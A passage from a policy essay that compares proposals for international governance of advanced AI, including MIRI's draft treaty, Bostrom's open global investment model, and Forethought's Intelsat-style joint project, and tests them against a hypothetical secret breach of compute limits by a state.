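An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits, which either country could veto. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

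MIRI's researchers acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Other countries would therefore have to join or face restrictions as non-parties.

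### Designs that use ownership

Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would let people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies would stay under their host country's law, with stronger corporate governance and whatever international rules states could agree on. The main national measure would therefore be to let foreigners buy and keep shares. The United States would have to loosen its current practice, because a federal committee reviews foreign investments in sensitive technology and can make investors give up voting rights or access to information.

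A foreign shareholder could help choose directors and, with a large enough block of shares, stop changes to the company's charter. The shareholder could not halt a training run that the board wanted, and even a foreign majority could not overrule the host government. Foreign shareholding would do more to spread the profits than to give other countries control. Sharing the profits would reduce those countries' fear of losing the race, as the cross-holdings do in the two-state example.

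The obvious objection is that the host government could tax away the profits or seize the company once AGI arrived, so the shares are least secure in the event they are meant to insure against. Bostrom defends his model largely by comparing it with the alternatives. A secret national project would give foreigners nothing, and a true international project would take longer to negotiate than his model, which uses existing company law and property rights. That is a fair defence against those alternatives, but it does not make the shares more secure.

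Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has explored a jointly governed AI project based on Intelsat, the body that built the first global system of communications satellites. Intelsat combined a national measure with an international agreement. Congress chartered a private company, Comsat, in 1962, and two years later it became the American shareholder in Intelsat, with 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest shareholder held, so Comsat could block them but needed partners to get them approved. A permanent agreement in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes.

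Forethought's AI version would be a coalition of democracies in which the United States kept the largest say. If the United States had 52 per cent of the votes, it could decide ordinary questions alone, so the other members' votes would give them very little influence over those decisions. If large training runs needed a two-thirds majority, the United States would have to find another 15 points, and the other members could stop a run if about 70 per cent of their combined votes opposed it. This vote would be much stronger than a shareholder's because it would apply to the training run itself. But it would bind only the project, so each member would also need a law against rival training runs on its territory to prevent companies from training outside the project.

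The Oxford blueprint for a multinational partnership, a 2025 report involving researchers at the university's AI Governance Initiative, is aimed mainly at middle powers. These countries would pool money, researchers and computing power to build advanced AI that none could afford alone. A partner could use its vote to secure safety rules inside the joint laboratory and fair access to its models, but the vote would not directly affect American or Chinese developers. The partnership might gain its members a place in negotiations, especially after the cut-off of June 2026 showed how dependent they were. It would also add a competitor to the race, though the members could limit the danger by committing in advance to any training cap that the United States and China accepted.

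### The designs compared

Some of these proposals leave terms open, and in those places the table gives what their structure implies.

| Design | National measure | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Penalty | Reward for joining | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Licensing and trade law | National regulator, then IAIO assessors | IAIO | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Access to members' markets | Leave and lose the certificate |
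| Four institutions (Belfield) | Licensing and export conditions | Regulators and agency inspectors | Agency, then the states that export chips | No new advanced chips | Chips and shared research | Leave and lose new chips |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Licensing with a power to pause | Auditors | Network of safety institutes | Pause of the project | Rivals face the same audits | As the treaty provides |
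| MIRI draft | Ban, licensing and chip controls | Inspectors and national intelligence | United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Supervised use of AI chips | Become a non-party, without access to AI chips |
| Open global investment | Host's company law and openness to foreign buyers | Directors, auditors and host regulator | Company board and host government | Lawsuits, loss of investors | Share of the profits | Sell the shares |
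| Forethought's project | Laws reserving frontier training for the project | Project staff and members | Members, by weighted vote | Loss of votes or access | Votes, profits and access to models | Withdraw and negotiate over assets |
| Oxford blueprint | Public funding of a joint laboratory | Partners' staff | Partner governments | Loss of access | Access to models | Withdraw and negotiate over assets |

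The ownership designs offer the most attractive rewards and the weakest penalties for leaving. A state that left Forethought's project would lose its share of future profits, but it could keep whatever its engineers had learned. Under certification or a chip agreement, the penalty grows as more countries join, because a state that leaves has fewer places to sell its products or buy chips.

### One breach under three designs

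Suppose a country licenses a company to train a model up to an agreed limit. Halfway through, the company asks to use three times as much computation. The ministry fears that a rival is catching up, so it lets the run continue and tells nobody.

Under certification, the official responsible for catching the breach works for the government that allowed it. The IAIO would assess the country's laws and enforcement, but if its reviews were as slow as the FATF's, the training run could end long before the next review. Other states' intelligence services might notice sooner. Trager and colleagues propose accepting such information under strict confidentiality, as the IAEA began to do after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear sites. An optional register of chips could provide another clue.

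If the evidence convinced the IAIO, it would withdraw the certificate and the trade bans would follow. The country could try to escape them by calling the training run military, since the regime excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on the country's size. A small exporter of AI services would lose far more from the bans than it would gain from one larger model. But if the country were the United States, the bans would cut the other members off from American models and chips, so they would probably look for a reason to wait.

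The MIRI draft would make the ministry's silence matter less, because international inspectors would already be monitoring the data centre and the rival's intelligence services would be watching it. The company could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose, because the draft treats any unauthorised training over its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Against a third country, the Executive Council could approve a surprise inspection, and the coalition could move from diplomacy to sanctions and then to disrupting the project.

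The Council would be nearly useless against the United States or China, because it approves these inspections by consensus and the accused country would be one of its two members. The other country would have to act on its own intelligence, and could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or restart its own training. The halt would then depend on each country's ability to retaliate alone, much as the pause does in Gan's model. MIRI's researchers evidently expect some of this, because their draft gives special support to independent checking by both countries.

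Under shared ownership, foreign investors with a director on the board might learn of the breach early. But the director would owe the company confidentiality and could be outvoted. Suppose the company is worth $800 billion and the larger model adds 10 per cent to its value. A foreign fund with a 5 per cent stake would gain $4 billion by keeping quiet. It might still object if it feared a catastrophe or a lawsuit, but its financial interest would align with the company's.

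Forethought's project would do better if it required a two-thirds vote before the extra computation could begin. Staff from other member countries could refuse to continue without that vote if they controlled something the computation needed. If all the chips and staff were in the United States, the American government could ignore the vote and finish the computation.

### Vetoes, chip supply and concentrated power

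Any design that includes both great powers has to give them a reason to accept decisions they may dislike. Trager and colleagues concede that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than in nuclear proliferation or aviation. One state might also use the IAIO to learn a rival's technical secrets. They therefore suggest leaving inspection to national regulators, and perhaps reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Another option is an independent body outside the UN. These measures would make it easier for the United States and China to join, but wouldn't make either more willing to vote for its own punishment. MIRI's researchers argue more bluntly that a state's power in the agreement should match its power in the world, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster.

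Vetoes matter less in Belfield's plan, which depends on the threat to withhold chips. That threat also encourages smuggling and the development of more efficient algorithms and rival chip industries. Belfield replied in 2024 that export controls already created these incentives, that smuggling was limited in scale, and that an independent supply was years if not decades away. He also argued that his agreement, unlike the controls, would offer China a way to regain access.

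The last of these arguments is still persuasive, but events have undermined the others. He expected the controls to last because both American parties supported them, but Washington relaxed them in 2025, partly for fear of losing the market to Huawei. An agreement that offers chips as a reward probably has to be reached while China still badly wants American ones.

Poorer countries have a different complaint, that they could lose access to chips or markets because they lack a regulator, even if they have trained no dangerous model. Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor companies on behalf of governments that asked for it, help those governments build their own agencies, and share safe AI technology. A country with two small data centres could then qualify without recruiting scarce specialists. This is a practical way to reduce the cost of compliance, but it gives the country little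 say over the standards. Belfield's proposed agency would share computing infrastructure and skills as well as policing them. He accepts that critics may still see an unfair divide like the one under the NPT, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might resent the conditions.

Share purchases would exclude poor countries more directly, because a government that struggles to service its debts cannot buy a meaningful part of a frontier developer the way a fund with $100 billion can. Open global investment would need to give such countries free or subsidised shares, and existing owners would have to pay for them.

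The objection about concentrated power is most serious for the MIRI draft and the joint projects. Under the draft, two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would supervise most of the world's advanced computing and monitor researchers. MIRI's researchers admit that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may well prefer the monitoring, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be giving up real freedom to prevent a remote danger.

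A joint Western project avoids putting Beijing in charge, but it removes the competition that now keeps any single developer or government from having the only frontier models. Forethought's own researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 against merging Western AGI development into one project, mainly for this reason. The case for Forethought's international version is that the United States would be more restrained if it shared votes with several countries than if it ran the project alone. That is true only if the partners have some physical control over the project, such as data centres on their territory or part of the cryptographic key needed to run the model. With votes alone, they would depend on the American government to respect the result.
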